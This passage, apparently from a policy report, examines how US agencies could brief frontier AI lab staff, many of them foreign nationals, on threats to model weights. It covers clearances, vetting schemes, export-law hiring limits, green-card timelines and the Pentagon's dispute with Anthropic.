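It is less clear whether banks have received read-ins over AI. In spring 2026 the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair reportedly held emergency briefings for Wall Street executives on the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos model. But Mint's *AI national security threat* doesn't describe the briefings as classified, so the executives may not have needed special permission.

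The legal basis for the 2018 read-ins is also uncertain, because ODNI did not cite one when it explained them to CyberScoop. The 1995 order on access allows temporary eligibility only while an investigation is under way. A 2010 order set up a programme for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector bodies, and ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) still cites it. In an emergency, section 4.2(b) of Obama's 2009 order on classification lets an agency head or a delegate disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must keep both the information and the number of recipients to a minimum. A briefing at a scheduled conference does not seem like an emergency, so ODNI probably relied on something else.

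The emergency clause matters for foreign nationals because it does not mention citizenship. In principle, the NSA could use it to tell the Canadian engineer that hackers are copying his lab's weights. However, the theft of a company's model is not an imminent threat to life, so the agency would have to argue that stopping it defends the homeland. That argument is plausible if the model could help an enemy attack power stations, but weak if the model offers only a small commercial advantage. There appears to be no public example of an agency giving a foreign national classified information this way, so a lab should not rely on it.

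A read-in could save months for uncleared Americans. In the hypothetical 40-person team, reading in every American who could get a clearance would raise the number of people an agency could brief from seven to 28 under the low assumptions, and from two to 12 under the high ones. The agency still could not brief the 24 foreign nationals in the high case.

A read-in also lasts only as long as the briefing. Suppose the NSA reads in an American infrastructure engineer on Monday, and on Wednesday he finds an account that the hackers may have created. He can report the account because he found it in the lab's own systems. But the NSA needs new permission before it can tell him what it knows about the account, and he still can't explain to his colleagues why he was looking for it.

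Election officials have since moved to a more permanent arrangement. A 2019 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to support DHS in sponsoring clearances, up to Top Secret, for eligible chief election officials as they take office. It also allows interim clearances for each official and one deputy. By March 2026 CISA was overseeing a clearance programme for election officials, according to a letter from the National Association of Secretaries of State. A lab could follow the same sequence, with read-ins for the first emergency and then clearances for the people who will be needed again.

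### Unclassified versions

An unclassified version is the only form of intelligence that an agency can give to the whole staff, whatever their citizenship, and it can be useful even when it is short. In 2020, for example, CISA and the FBI warned state and local election officials that Iranian hackers were targeting them and their systems, according to NASS. Labs can add general advice. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners, Mint reports. But the maintainers can't learn from advice like this that the hackers are using expired credentials.

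### Release through an allied government

A REL TO marking names governments because a government can promise to protect what it receives. It has secure rooms, its own clearance system and laws against leaks, and if it fails to protect a report, the United States can stop sharing with it. An individual engineer can't offer these assurances. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 7*, from President Trump's first term, makes the same distinction, listing foreign governments and private-sector partners as separate recipients of releasable threat information.

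An ally can nevertheless decide to brief its own citizen. Suppose the NSA marks its report on the expired credentials as releasable to the United Kingdom and passes it to GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. GCHQ would have to check that the lab's researcher in London still held a British clearance at the right level and needed the information. It would normally also need the NSA's consent to share the report outside the British government. She could then hear the warning in a secure room in London and start looking for the flaw that afternoon.

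Like the cleared head of security in San Francisco, she couldn't explain the problem to the Canadian and Chinese colleagues who maintain the software with her. To compare notes by phone, the two women would need a secure line, and each would need confirmation that the other was allowed to hear the information.

The Canadian engineer is harder to reach because he works in San Francisco. Canadian officials would have to brief him at a consulate or bring him home, and they might reasonably ask why they should protect an American company that the US government could warn directly. They would have a better reason to brief him if the hackers were also targeting the lab's office in Toronto.

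Whether an employee's own government could brief them on American intelligence depends on the country. The United States has shared intelligence closely with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for decades, but it will not share intelligence about Chinese hackers with China's government so that it can brief Chinese citizens. In CSET's study of leading researchers, those from China outnumbered those from the United Kingdom by five to one, so allied governments could probably brief only a small share of labs' foreign staff. There appears to be no public example of an ally briefing a frontier lab's employee on American intelligence, so nobody outside government can say how long it would take.

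### Government help with vetting

Personnel vetting covers checks on an employee's background, contacts and conduct, whether or not they lead to a clearance. It helps a lab decide whom to trust with its models. Labs may get government help with vetting under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) gave agencies until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include "sharing threat intelligence" and "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as help securing data centres and technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

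The memorandum creates no exception to the clearance rules, so an agency can still share classified intelligence only with someone eligible to receive it. But the memorandum doesn't restrict vetting help to citizens. An agency could check the Chinese green-card holder against its own records and tell the lab whether it had any concerns, without telling her or the lab what those records contain.

How much of this existed by the deadline is unclear. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by late August the NSA had a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, though its deputy director did not name the participating companies. That is evidence of cooperation between the agency and the labs but has no direct bearing on staff vetting. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times in November that it ran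 strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, which it described as its own measures. An agency could still be helping privately, since neither side would have much reason to publicise it.

A lab can't insist on government help. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), stresses that the partnerships are voluntary, and the memorandum gives companies no right they could enforce in court. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include threat intelligence sharing. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon could therefore keep receiving warnings for a while, but it might lose the contract that justified its facility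 clearance.

Another part of the memorandum could help uncleared Americans. It orders officials to start setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who can assist with national security problems. People who act on an agency's behalf can be given access to classified information, so membership might give an engineer at a lab a reason to apply for a clearance. Crowell & Moring point out that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve will work. The reserve also wouldn't help foreign nationals unless the citizenship rule changed.

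### Technology control plans

Just Security proposed in July 2026 that labs manage their foreign staff with technology control plans, shortly after a short-lived export-control order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models. These plans set out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used them for decades. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and self-evaluation.

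AI labs would have to adapt the information-security part. Most companies log who opened which file, but an unreleased model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. For example, an engineer might ask it how to make a nerve agent more stable and get an answer that export law restricts. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what employees ask their internal models and what the models reply.

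Staff screening would become stricter as an employee's access increased:

- Most employees would go through a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
- Those who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities, would also answer questions about "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties.
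- The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. Labs could borrow criteria from the government's adjudicative guidelines, such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

The questions about contacts come from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for military technology. Under one provision, nationality alone does not bar a person from receiving certain transfers if the organisation screens for such contacts or relies on a clearance from the person's host government. The British researcher's UK clearance could therefore help her work with some controlled technology, but it gives her no access to American intelligence.

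Screening would not always remove the need for an export licence. Labs can share some technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese citizens to work with military technology, so Just Security expects labs to keep them out of some weapons-related tests. These employees could still use the models for other work.

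A plan that follows export law too closely would also miss people, because the law counts permanent residents as US persons. A lab that asked only "foreign persons" about their foreign contacts would skip the Chinese green-card holder. It would also have skipped Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer who has pleaded not guilty over the hidden recorder, because he is a Saudi citizen with permanent residence, as Mint reports. Asking about his foreign contacts might have revealed nothing, however.

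### The SL5 Task Force's five levels

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that covers every position in a lab. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from frontier labs. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly defeat the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The security chiefs of OpenAI and other companies contributed to the draft, but this does not mean they endorse it or that their companies follow it.

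A lab would assign each position one of five "sensitivity levels" (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on its access to the most important models and the systems that protect them. An office assistant might be at SenL-1, while the few people who handle weights directly would be at SenL-5. All employees would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one clearance applicants fill in. At the top two levels, someone would also interview the employee and their references.

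Employees would accept more obligations at each level. Those at the first two levels would sign an ordinary nondisclosure agreement and accept monitoring. SenL-3 would add a requirement to report foreign contacts and limits on outside jobs, and SenL-4 would add a requirement to give notice of travel. SenL-5 would add special rules for handling model weights and some restrictions after the employee left the company. In the most secure areas, two people with SenL-5 would have to be present at all times, and they would escort everyone else.

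The lab would repeat its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Over five years, an employee at the lowest level would go through three repeat checks and one at the highest would go through four. The levels differ much more in the depth of the checks and in how closely the lab monitors people between them. Monitoring matters because an honest recruit can come under pressure later. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that an identity check alone can miss threats that develop over time, according to Mint. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is sensible.

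The two proposals agree that the harm a person could do should determine how closely a lab checks them, and the government already works this way. It grades its own national security positions by potential damage, though it uses three levels rather than five, according to eCFR. The proposals differ mainly in their purpose:

| | Just Security's proposal | SL5 draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Keep employing foreign staff without breaking export law | Protect the most important models from the most capable states |
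| Main focus | Foreign persons with sensitive access | Everyone, according to their position |
| Deepest checks | Criteria from clearance decisions, a questionnaire and continuous checks | Disclosure form, interviews and intensive monitoring |
| Treatment of nationality | Matters for licences, and contacts with certain countries matter for vetting | Standards for non-US citizens not yet settled |

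The last row is a serious gap in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-US citizens and of staff in foreign offices as an open question. A company would probably find it even harder than government investigators do to check an engineer's years in Shanghai. Treating missing records as a warning sign would penalise people for where they grew up, but ignoring the gap would leave the company's checks weakest for some of the people whom a foreign government could most easily pressure.

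Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting is enough for anyone. They call it "inherently limited" and suggest that labs may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. A company can find out that an applicant has large debts, for example, but not that his name appeared in an intercepted message. The vetting help in the June memorandum could fill part of that gap.

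Labs already limit access by role. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. OpenAI has separated its private meeting rooms from its public ones, and Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. These measures apply to Americans and foreigners alike.

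### California's law on investigative consumer reports

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits secret checks on employees. According to Just Security, a lab that pays an outside firm for an investigative report on an employee or applicant must disclose in writing what the inquiry covers, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy.

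Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." For example, a lab's investigators might find that an applicant's main reference works for a company with links to a foreign intelligence service. If the applicant is a spy, a copy of the report would warn him and show his handlers which part of his cover story had failed.

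But the right to a copy also protects innocent people. Investigators may have confused the reference with someone who has the same name, and the applicant may be the only person who can point this out. Such mistakes are more likely to affect people with common Chinese or Arabic names that have several English spellings.

Just Security suggests two ways around the law. In the first, which uses the help offered in the June memorandum, the government would keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation on whether the person should have access. The lab would then have less to disclose, but a foreign engineer rejected for a private job after a secret check might get neither written reasons nor an appeal, unlike an American who is refused a clearance. Any such scheme should therefore include an independent reviewer who can see the evidence.

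The other proposal is for Congress to override the state's procedural rules only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. This would be more open than an unexplained recommendation, because Congress would have to specify which jobs it covered. A narrow definition might include the 25 people in the earlier example who can change the credential system, while a broad one could take away the right to a copy from thousands of ordinary engineers.

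Neither change would solve every legal problem, because employers also have to follow other state rules on privacy and automated decisions. Thiergart and colleagues list staff monitoring in California and Illinois as another unresolved question.

### What vetting can and cannot justify

The "SenL-5 clearance" in the SL5 draft is a company's decision about access to its own property, not a government clearance. If the Chinese green-card holder passed every interview and reached SenL-5, the lab could reasonably trust her with the weights, subject to export law, but the NSA still couldn't show her a classified report about the people trying to steal them. The government makes a similar distinction in its own workforce. RAND, a research organisation, notes that people in "public trust" positions are vetted even though their jobs need no classified information.

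Vetting can still make a cleared team more effective. If the lab has good reason to trust the maintainers, the head of security can let them investigate freely and believe what they report. An agency might also approve a fuller unclassified warning if it knows only a few carefully vetted people will read it.

The table sets out whom each route could reach and what it could convey.

| Route | Whom it reaches | What it can convey |
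|---|---|---|
| One-time read-in | Uncleared US citizens, with no known case of a foreign national | One classified briefing |
| Emergency disclosure under the 2009 order | In principle anyone, including foreign nationals, if the agency agrees | The minimum classified information that the emergency requires |
| Limited Access Authorization | Non-citizens with rare skills on a classified contract | Specified information up to Secret, but no intelligence |
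| Unclassified version | All staff | What to look for and what to fix, often without the details that would reveal the source |
| Release through an allied government | Citizens of that country, if its government chooses to brief them | Classified intelligence that the US has agreed to release |
| Vetting with government help | Staff of companies that take part, including foreign nationals | A recommendation about trust, but no classified information |
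| Technology control plan | Mainly foreign persons under export law, though a lab can include everyone | Access to models and technology, subject to licences, but no classified information |
| SL5 sensitivity levels | All staff, though the standards for non-citizens are unsettled | Access to models and weights, but no classified information |

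## Can a lab get more clearable staff through hiring or immigration?

A lab can recruit people who already hold clearances, but it can require US citizenship only for jobs that a law or a government contract reserves for citizens. It can also help its foreign employees become citizens, which is much slower. A British researcher with a strong publication record who joined a lab in December 2026 could expect to hold a clearance in about eight years. For many Indian researchers, it would take more than twenty years.

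### When may an employer insist on citizenship?

Congress has banned most citizenship requirements in private hiring. *Unfair Immigration-related Employment Practices* (8 U.S.C. 1324b) covers hiring, firing and recruitment for a fee. It makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires a particular citizenship status, or where the attorney general finds such a requirement essential for doing business with a government agency.

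The ban protects citizens, refugees, asylees and most green-card holders. Green-card holders lose the protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The ban doesn't cover people on temporary visas, so a lab may decline to sponsor them, although some courts let non-citizens sue under an 1866 civil rights statute. Among the ten engineers who maintain the training software, the ban protects the five citizens, and the two green-card holders unless they have missed the six-month deadline. It doesn't protect the two engineers on work visas or the one who works in London.

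The section also lets an employer prefer a citizen to a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified. A lab can use this rule to choose between two finalists for one job, but it can't adopt a policy of ignoring applications from green-card holders.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 separately bans discrimination by national origin at companies with at least 15 employees. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that a citizenship requirement does not by itself violate this ban, but an employer can't use one as a cover for excluding people of a particular national origin. A lab therefore can't refuse to consider an American applicant because they were born in Tehran.

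Title VII also has a security exception, which lets an employer turn down or dismiss someone who has not met a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. If the engineer with parents in Chengdu applies for a cleared post and the government refuses him a clearance, the lab can give the post to someone else. But if the lab lets other new hires apply for clearances after they start, it should give him the same chance rather than assume that his parents will count against him.

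### Three job advertisements

A lab hiring a security officer for a classified contract can lawfully write, "Applicants must be US citizens and hold a Top Secret clearance, as our government contract requires," because only citizens can hold clearances and the contract calls for one. OpenAI's *Industrial Security* is a real advertisement of this kind, and it also asks for expert knowledge of the contractor rules. The lab may not add "no dual citizens" or "born in the United States", because the clearance rules don't exclude dual citizens or require birth in the United States.

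Suppose a lab wants a threat-intelligence analyst to study hacking groups, mostly from public reports and the lab's own logs. It advertises the job as "US citizens only" because the FBI might one day brief the analyst. That restriction is probably unlawful, because the briefings would be useful but no law, order or contract requires the analyst to attend them. "An active clearance is an advantage" is much safer wording, and OpenAI takes this approach in its advertisement for a cyber evaluation lead. Only citizens can hold a clearance, so a rejected green-card holder could still argue that the lab was using it as a substitute for citizenship. The lab's best answer would be that the analyst actually uses the clearance.

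If the lab wins a contract under which the analyst needs classified access, however, it could require citizenship for that job. Labs therefore have a reason to put some of their threat analysts on classified contracts, provided the contracting agency agrees that the work needs them.

Suppose a lab advertises for a research scientist and writes, "Because of export controls, applicants must be US citizens." This is unlawful. The lab needs no export licence to show controlled technology to green-card holders, refugees or asylees. It may ask a new hire about their status to check whether it needs a licence, but it should keep that question separate from the standard check of permission to work. It may also decline to hire a visa holder for whom it would need a licence. A Justice Department guidance sheet (2019) describes jobs that must be limited by citizenship status as "rare".

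Even lawful hiring for cleared jobs adds few of the people a lab most needs to brief. Under the high assumptions, if the 40-person team from the separate staffing example created four new cleared security posts, the number of people who have or could get a clearance would rise from 12 of 40 to 16 of 44. But the team would still have only four citizens among its 25 infrastructure engineers, the people who can repair its training software.

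### Employers who misread the export rules

Other companies have made the mistake in the research advertisement. In 2019 the Justice Department settled with Honda Aircraft over at least 25 job postings that illegally limited applicants by citizenship status. The department concluded that Honda Aircraft had misunderstood the export rules, and the company paid a civil penalty of $44,626.

In the best-known case, the Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to hire them between 2018 and 2022. The department said SpaceX had wrongly claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The company denied discriminating. A federal judge in Texas halted the proceedings that November because of doubts about whether the administrative judges who hear such cases hold office constitutionally.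 The department dropped the case in February 2025. No court decided whether SpaceX had misread the export rules, and a lab that copied its approach could still face a claim.

Recent enforcement has concentrated on employers that favour foreign workers over Americans. The Justice Department's *Settlements and Lawsuits* lists a July 2026 agreement with Creative Team, a Texas consultancy that had advertised a job only for people on H-1B visas and agreed to pay the maximum civil penalty of $4,730. Larger employers have paid far more. Facebook paid $14 million to settle a case over its H-1B and green-card hiring practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* (2022), and OpenAI settled similar allegations for $3.2 million in August 2026. The law also protects green-card holders from a lab that wants only Americans.

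### How long does it take to go from a visa to a clearance?

Suppose three researchers join a lab in December 2026 on temporary visas. One was born in India, one in China and one in Britain, and the lab wants all three to be able to hold a Top Secret clearance as soon as possible. Each has to get through four stages:

1. **Temporary visa.** The H-1B normally lasts up to six years, though people waiting for a green card can usually extend it. The lab uses this time to prepare and file the green-card petition.
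2. **The green-card queue.** The law sets aside at least 140,000 employment-based green cards a year. It also generally limits people from any one country to 7% of the combined total for employment and family sponsorship, as Business Today's *EB 2 vs EB 3* explains. Each applicant gets a "priority date", which marks their place in the queue. They can receive a green card once the State Department's monthly bulletin shows a cut-off later than that date.
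3. **Permanent residence and naturalisation.** Most immigrants must hold a green card for five years before they can apply for citizenship, according to The World's *Under Trump, immigrants face increasingly long and complicated road to citizenship* (2019). Many spouses of citizens need only three. The average wait for a decision has since grown to nearly 13 months, as reported in Hindustan Times' *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time*.
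4. **Clearance.** The latest figure for contractors' Top Secret clearances is 243 days, before any time for SCI access.

Unlike the clearance rules, which depend on citizenship, the green card queue depends on country of birth. A researcher born in Delhi who later became British waits in the Indian queue, unless she can use the birth country of a spouse immigrating with her.

Two green-card categories matter most to AI researchers. EB-2 covers people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. EB-1 covers "priority workers", such as outstanding researchers and people with extraordinary ability. In December 2026 the EB-2 cut-offs were 1 November 2013 for India and 1 October 2021 for China, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026*. For Britain and most other countries, The Indian Express' *US visa bulletin November 2026* gives a cut-off of 1 April 2025, and Business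 Standard's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* shows that it did not change in December.

The EB-1 cut-off date was 1 August 2023 for China and, according to Hindustan Times' *US visa bulletin December 2026*, 1 February 2023 for India. Most other countries had no EB-1 queue in the State Department's July bulletin, and the table assumes this is still true for Britain.

Each queue in the table is the gap between the cut-off date and 1 December 2026. The one year allowed for paperwork outside the queue is an assumption, not an official processing time.

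| Years | Born in India | Born in China | Born in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork on a temporary visa (assumed) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Queue in EB-2 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Queue in EB-1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Permanent residence | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Naturalisation | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Top Secret clearance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Total through EB-2** | **20.9** | **13.0** | **9.5** |
| **Total through EB-1** | **11.6** | **11.1** | **7.8** |

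The Indian researcher in EB-2 spends longer in the queue than in all the other stages combined. For the Chinese researcher, the queue takes about as long as the five years of permanent residence, and for the British researcher, those five years are more than half the total. The clearance is the shortest stage for all three, unless family ties lead to a dispute.

These totals may be too low for the Indian and Chinese researchers, because the gap shows how far back the queue has reached and does not predict how long a new applicant will wait. UT Southwestern's *December 2025 Visa Bulletin* gives the cut-offs from a year earlier. Over the following twelve months, India's EB-2 date moved forward by only five and a half months and China's by four. At those rates, the Indian researcher would wait about 28 years and the Chinese researcher about 15. EB-1 moved faster, and at its recent rates the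 Indian researcher would wait about four years and the Chinese researcher about six.

However, one year's movement doesn't reliably predict the next decade's. UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* shows that no EB-2 green cards were available that month to people born in India, while people born in Britain had no EB-2 queue. By October, people born in Britain had a cut-off date of January 2025. The State Department had also moved some dates forward because it was issuing fewer immigrant visas after new security measures, and it has warned that dates may move back again.

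### What a lab can speed up

A lab can influence the green card category more than any other part of the timeline. Moving the Indian researcher from EB-2 to EB-1 would save about nine years at the current gaps. Someone with an approved EB-2 petition can generally keep its priority date, so an Indian engineer whose lab filed for her in 2019 could go straight to the front of the EB-1 queue if she now qualifies. EB-1 also needs no labour certification, so the lab avoids the recruitment tests behind the Facebook and OpenAI settlements. But the evidence has to be strong, and extraordinary ability is easier to show for a well-known researcher than for an engineer who keeps a training cluster running and has never published.

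A lab can get cleared staff soonest from green-card holders who have already completed the five years of residence required for citizenship. Naturalisation takes about 13 months and a clearance another eight, just under two years in total. Many people in this position have never applied. NPR's *2025 was one of most volatile years ever for U.S. naturalizations* (2026) describes Johanan Rivera, a Mexican immigrant who waited until his fifteenth year in the United States because he feared losing his "Mexicanness". Chinese and Indian researchers give up more, since they lose their original nationality when they naturalise elsewhere. The lab can offer everyone free legal help with citizenship, without pressing anyone to take it.

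### The $100,000 H-1B fee

The best-known recent change affects the start of the route. On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment for certain new H-1B petitions. It applied mainly to workers outside the United States, so a lab would have had to pay it for a researcher in Bangalore but not for one finishing a doctorate at Stanford.

Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. In June 2026, a judge in Massachusetts struck it down, finding that it worked as a tax that the president had no power to impose. An appeals court then refused to reinstate it while the government appeals, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026).

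In September 2026, President Trump extended the payment requirement until 21 September 2027. Twelve days later a judge in California also blocked it, because the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking process. The government has appealed that decision too. For now employers do not have to pay, and Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* reports that the immigration agency, USCIS, has begun approving some petitions without it. But a lab that files now might still get a bill. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* notes that USCIS says the government intends to collect the money if the courts lift their orders.

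A second fee could apply to more of the labs' recruits. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual H-1B quota, including the one for the Stanford graduate. DHS had not finalized the rule by early October.

Shen (2026), in *Comment to DHS's NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265*, objects to the proposed fee on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. He notes that DHS acknowledges a drop of more than 90% in petitions for workers abroad under the first fee. The Chamber represents employers and has sued over that fee, but the figure comes from the government. Frontier labs can probably afford either fee for a researcher they badly want. Neither fee would lengthen the route for people already on it, but fewer foreign recruits would join them. That would raise the clearable share of a lab's staff only by making the staff less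 international.

### Delays further along the route

Green-card applicants also face new uncertainty. In a May 2026 memo, USCIS told its officers to treat an application made inside the United States as "extraordinary discretionary relief". Its spokesman said people on temporary visas would have to go home to apply except in extraordinary circumstances. After protests, the Department of Homeland Security said the memo only restated existing law (Samson 2026, *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom*).

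Many lab employees may escape the worst effects of the new USCIS policy memo. Mondaq's *Lo que debe saber sobre el Nuevo Memorando de Política del USCIS*, a legal commentary in Spanish, explains that the memo makes an exception for visas that already let the holder seek a green card, such as the H-1B. Officers can also count work in a key industry in an applicant's favour. Canadians on TN visas, which many Canadian professionals use, are in a weaker position because TN holders are expected to go home eventually.

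Unions, university groups and six applicants sued on 5 October over the memo and an August policy that lets officers deny some applications without first asking for missing evidence. The lawsuit does not suspend either policy, according to MundoNow's *Lawsuit Challenges USCIS Green Card Policies* (2026). Applying from abroad could also strand a researcher there, because consulates are running late on green-card interviews, according to Pabian Law (2026). In the United States, almost all employment-based applicants must now attend an interview, up from about a fifth, a former USCIS official says in Gazeta News' *Aprovações de cidadania americana caem 73% no primeiro ano do segundo mandato* (2026).

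Naturalisation has slowed the most. USCIS decided about 71,000 cases between April and June 2026, down from about 265,000 in the same months of 2025. The average wait rose from just over seven months at the start of 2026 to more than a year by August. In Baltimore and Fresno it is at least 15 months. The agency has introduced a harder civics test, social-media screening and neighbourhood investigations, and has paused decisions for people from countries it considers high-risk.

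Applicants approved for naturalization don't become citizens until they take the oath. Gazeta News reports that some have waited several extra months for a ceremony that used to follow approval within a month or two. The lab can't submit a clearance application for them while they wait.

All this has added about half a year to the average route, which is little compared with thirteen years in the Indian queue. The risk of refusal may matter more. In Baltimore the share of applications refused rose from under 7% to 35% in a year, and in Los Angeles it doubled to more than 18%. But the number of refusals has fallen nationally because the agency is deciding far fewer cases.

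### Proposals for faster citizenship

At the April 2026 event on Capitol Hill, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed changing the law to give them an "accelerated pathway to citizenship", according to a Washington Post passage quoted on Slashdot. OpenAI would benefit because it employs so many foreign researchers, but so would the government if it wants to brief the people who build the models.

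Her phrase doesn't specify which stage to accelerate, and the choice makes a large difference. The table shows how two possible changes would affect the three researchers in EB-2.

| Total years to a Top Secret clearance | Born in India | Born in China | Born in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 20.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| One year of permanent residence instead of five | 16.9 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
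| No green-card queue | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Both changes | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

A shorter residence period would cut the British researcher's wait by the largest proportion, but the Indian researcher would still wait almost 17 years. Exempting frontier AI staff from the queue would help him far more. Congress would have to make either change, and it would also have to define "frontier AI staff" to keep software companies in general from claiming the exemption.

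Congress has created faster routes to residence and citizenship for national security before. Under the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, the CIA's director and immigration officials can jointly admit up to 100 people a year as permanent residents, including their families, even if ordinary immigration law would exclude them. Under 8 U.S.C. 1427(f), up to five people a year can naturalise without completing the usual residence period if they have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence and have lived in the country for at least a year. These laws show that Congress will speed up immigration to gain intelligence value, but one large lab could use up both quotas by itself.

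Military service offers a route to citizenship on a larger scale. A green-card holder can apply after one year of honourable service in peacetime. During designated periods of hostilities, people who serve honourably can apply with no minimum period of residence. From 2009 the Pentagon used the wartime rule in a programme called MAVNI to recruit more than 10,000 immigrants with scarce language or medical skills, many of them on temporary visas. MAVNI is the closest model for a citizenship route based on skills.

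The Pentagon stopped taking new recruits into the program in 2016 because of security concerns, and the extra checks it imposed left thousands of people waiting, some for years. One recruit, a Chinese citizen named Ji Chaoqun, had joined the Army Reserve while secretly working for Chinese intelligence. A jury convicted him in 2022. One spy among more than 10,000 recruits is weak evidence against the others, but a spy at a frontier lab could do much more damage than one in the Army Reserve.

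The most serious objection to Mulligan's proposal is that an adjudicator could still refuse a clearance to a new citizen whose parents live in Shanghai. Faster naturalisation could even make a refusal more likely. A researcher who became a citizen after four years would have fewer American ties to offset her family ties abroad than one who had waited thirteen, and investigators would have to check more of her recent life in China.

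This objection is strong for researchers with close family in China and much weaker for those from Britain or Canada. The government could reduce it by starting the background investigation while the person still holds a green card and deciding the case soon after the citizenship oath. That would save up to eight months. A researcher whose parents are likely to be an obstacle would also find out before the lab builds its cleared team around her.

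## Should frontier labs employ fewer foreign nationals?

If a lab stopped employing foreign nationals, a larger share of its staff could hold clearances, but an agency couldn't necessarily brief more people. In the hypothetical 40-person security and infrastructure team, under the high assumptions, 24 people are foreign nationals and 12 of the 16 citizens could get a clearance. Dismissing all 24 would raise the clearable share from 30% to 75%, but the same 12 people would be clearable, and the team would lose 21 of its 25 infrastructure engineers. The number of clearable staff would rise only if the lab hired citizens as replacements. If it hired 24 and a quarter of them failed the investigation or declined to apply, 30 of the 40 staff would be clearable.

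People who want labs to hire fewer foreign nationals mostly fear that foreign staff, especially Chinese citizens, will steal the models. The clearance rules don't address who may work on the models.

### The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's staff

The Pentagon made this argument in March 2026, during a dispute that began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "significant supply chain risk", and his department ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington.

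Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, stated in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including many from China. He said this increased the risk from adversaries because those employees might comply with China's National Intelligence Law. He accepted that other frontier labs ran the same risk, but said their leaders' security assurances and trustworthy behaviour reduced it.

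That concession weakens the declaration as an argument about hiring. If good management can offset the risk at one lab, the government has reason to examine how a lab is managed before where its staff come from. No one appears to have publicly alleged in the case that any particular Anthropic employee passed secrets to China.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied for the company that its staff had gone through the government's clearance vetting and that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared staff to build models for classified systems. This answers the charge for the product the Pentagon was buying, but it doesn't show what checks Anthropic had made on the people who work on its other models.

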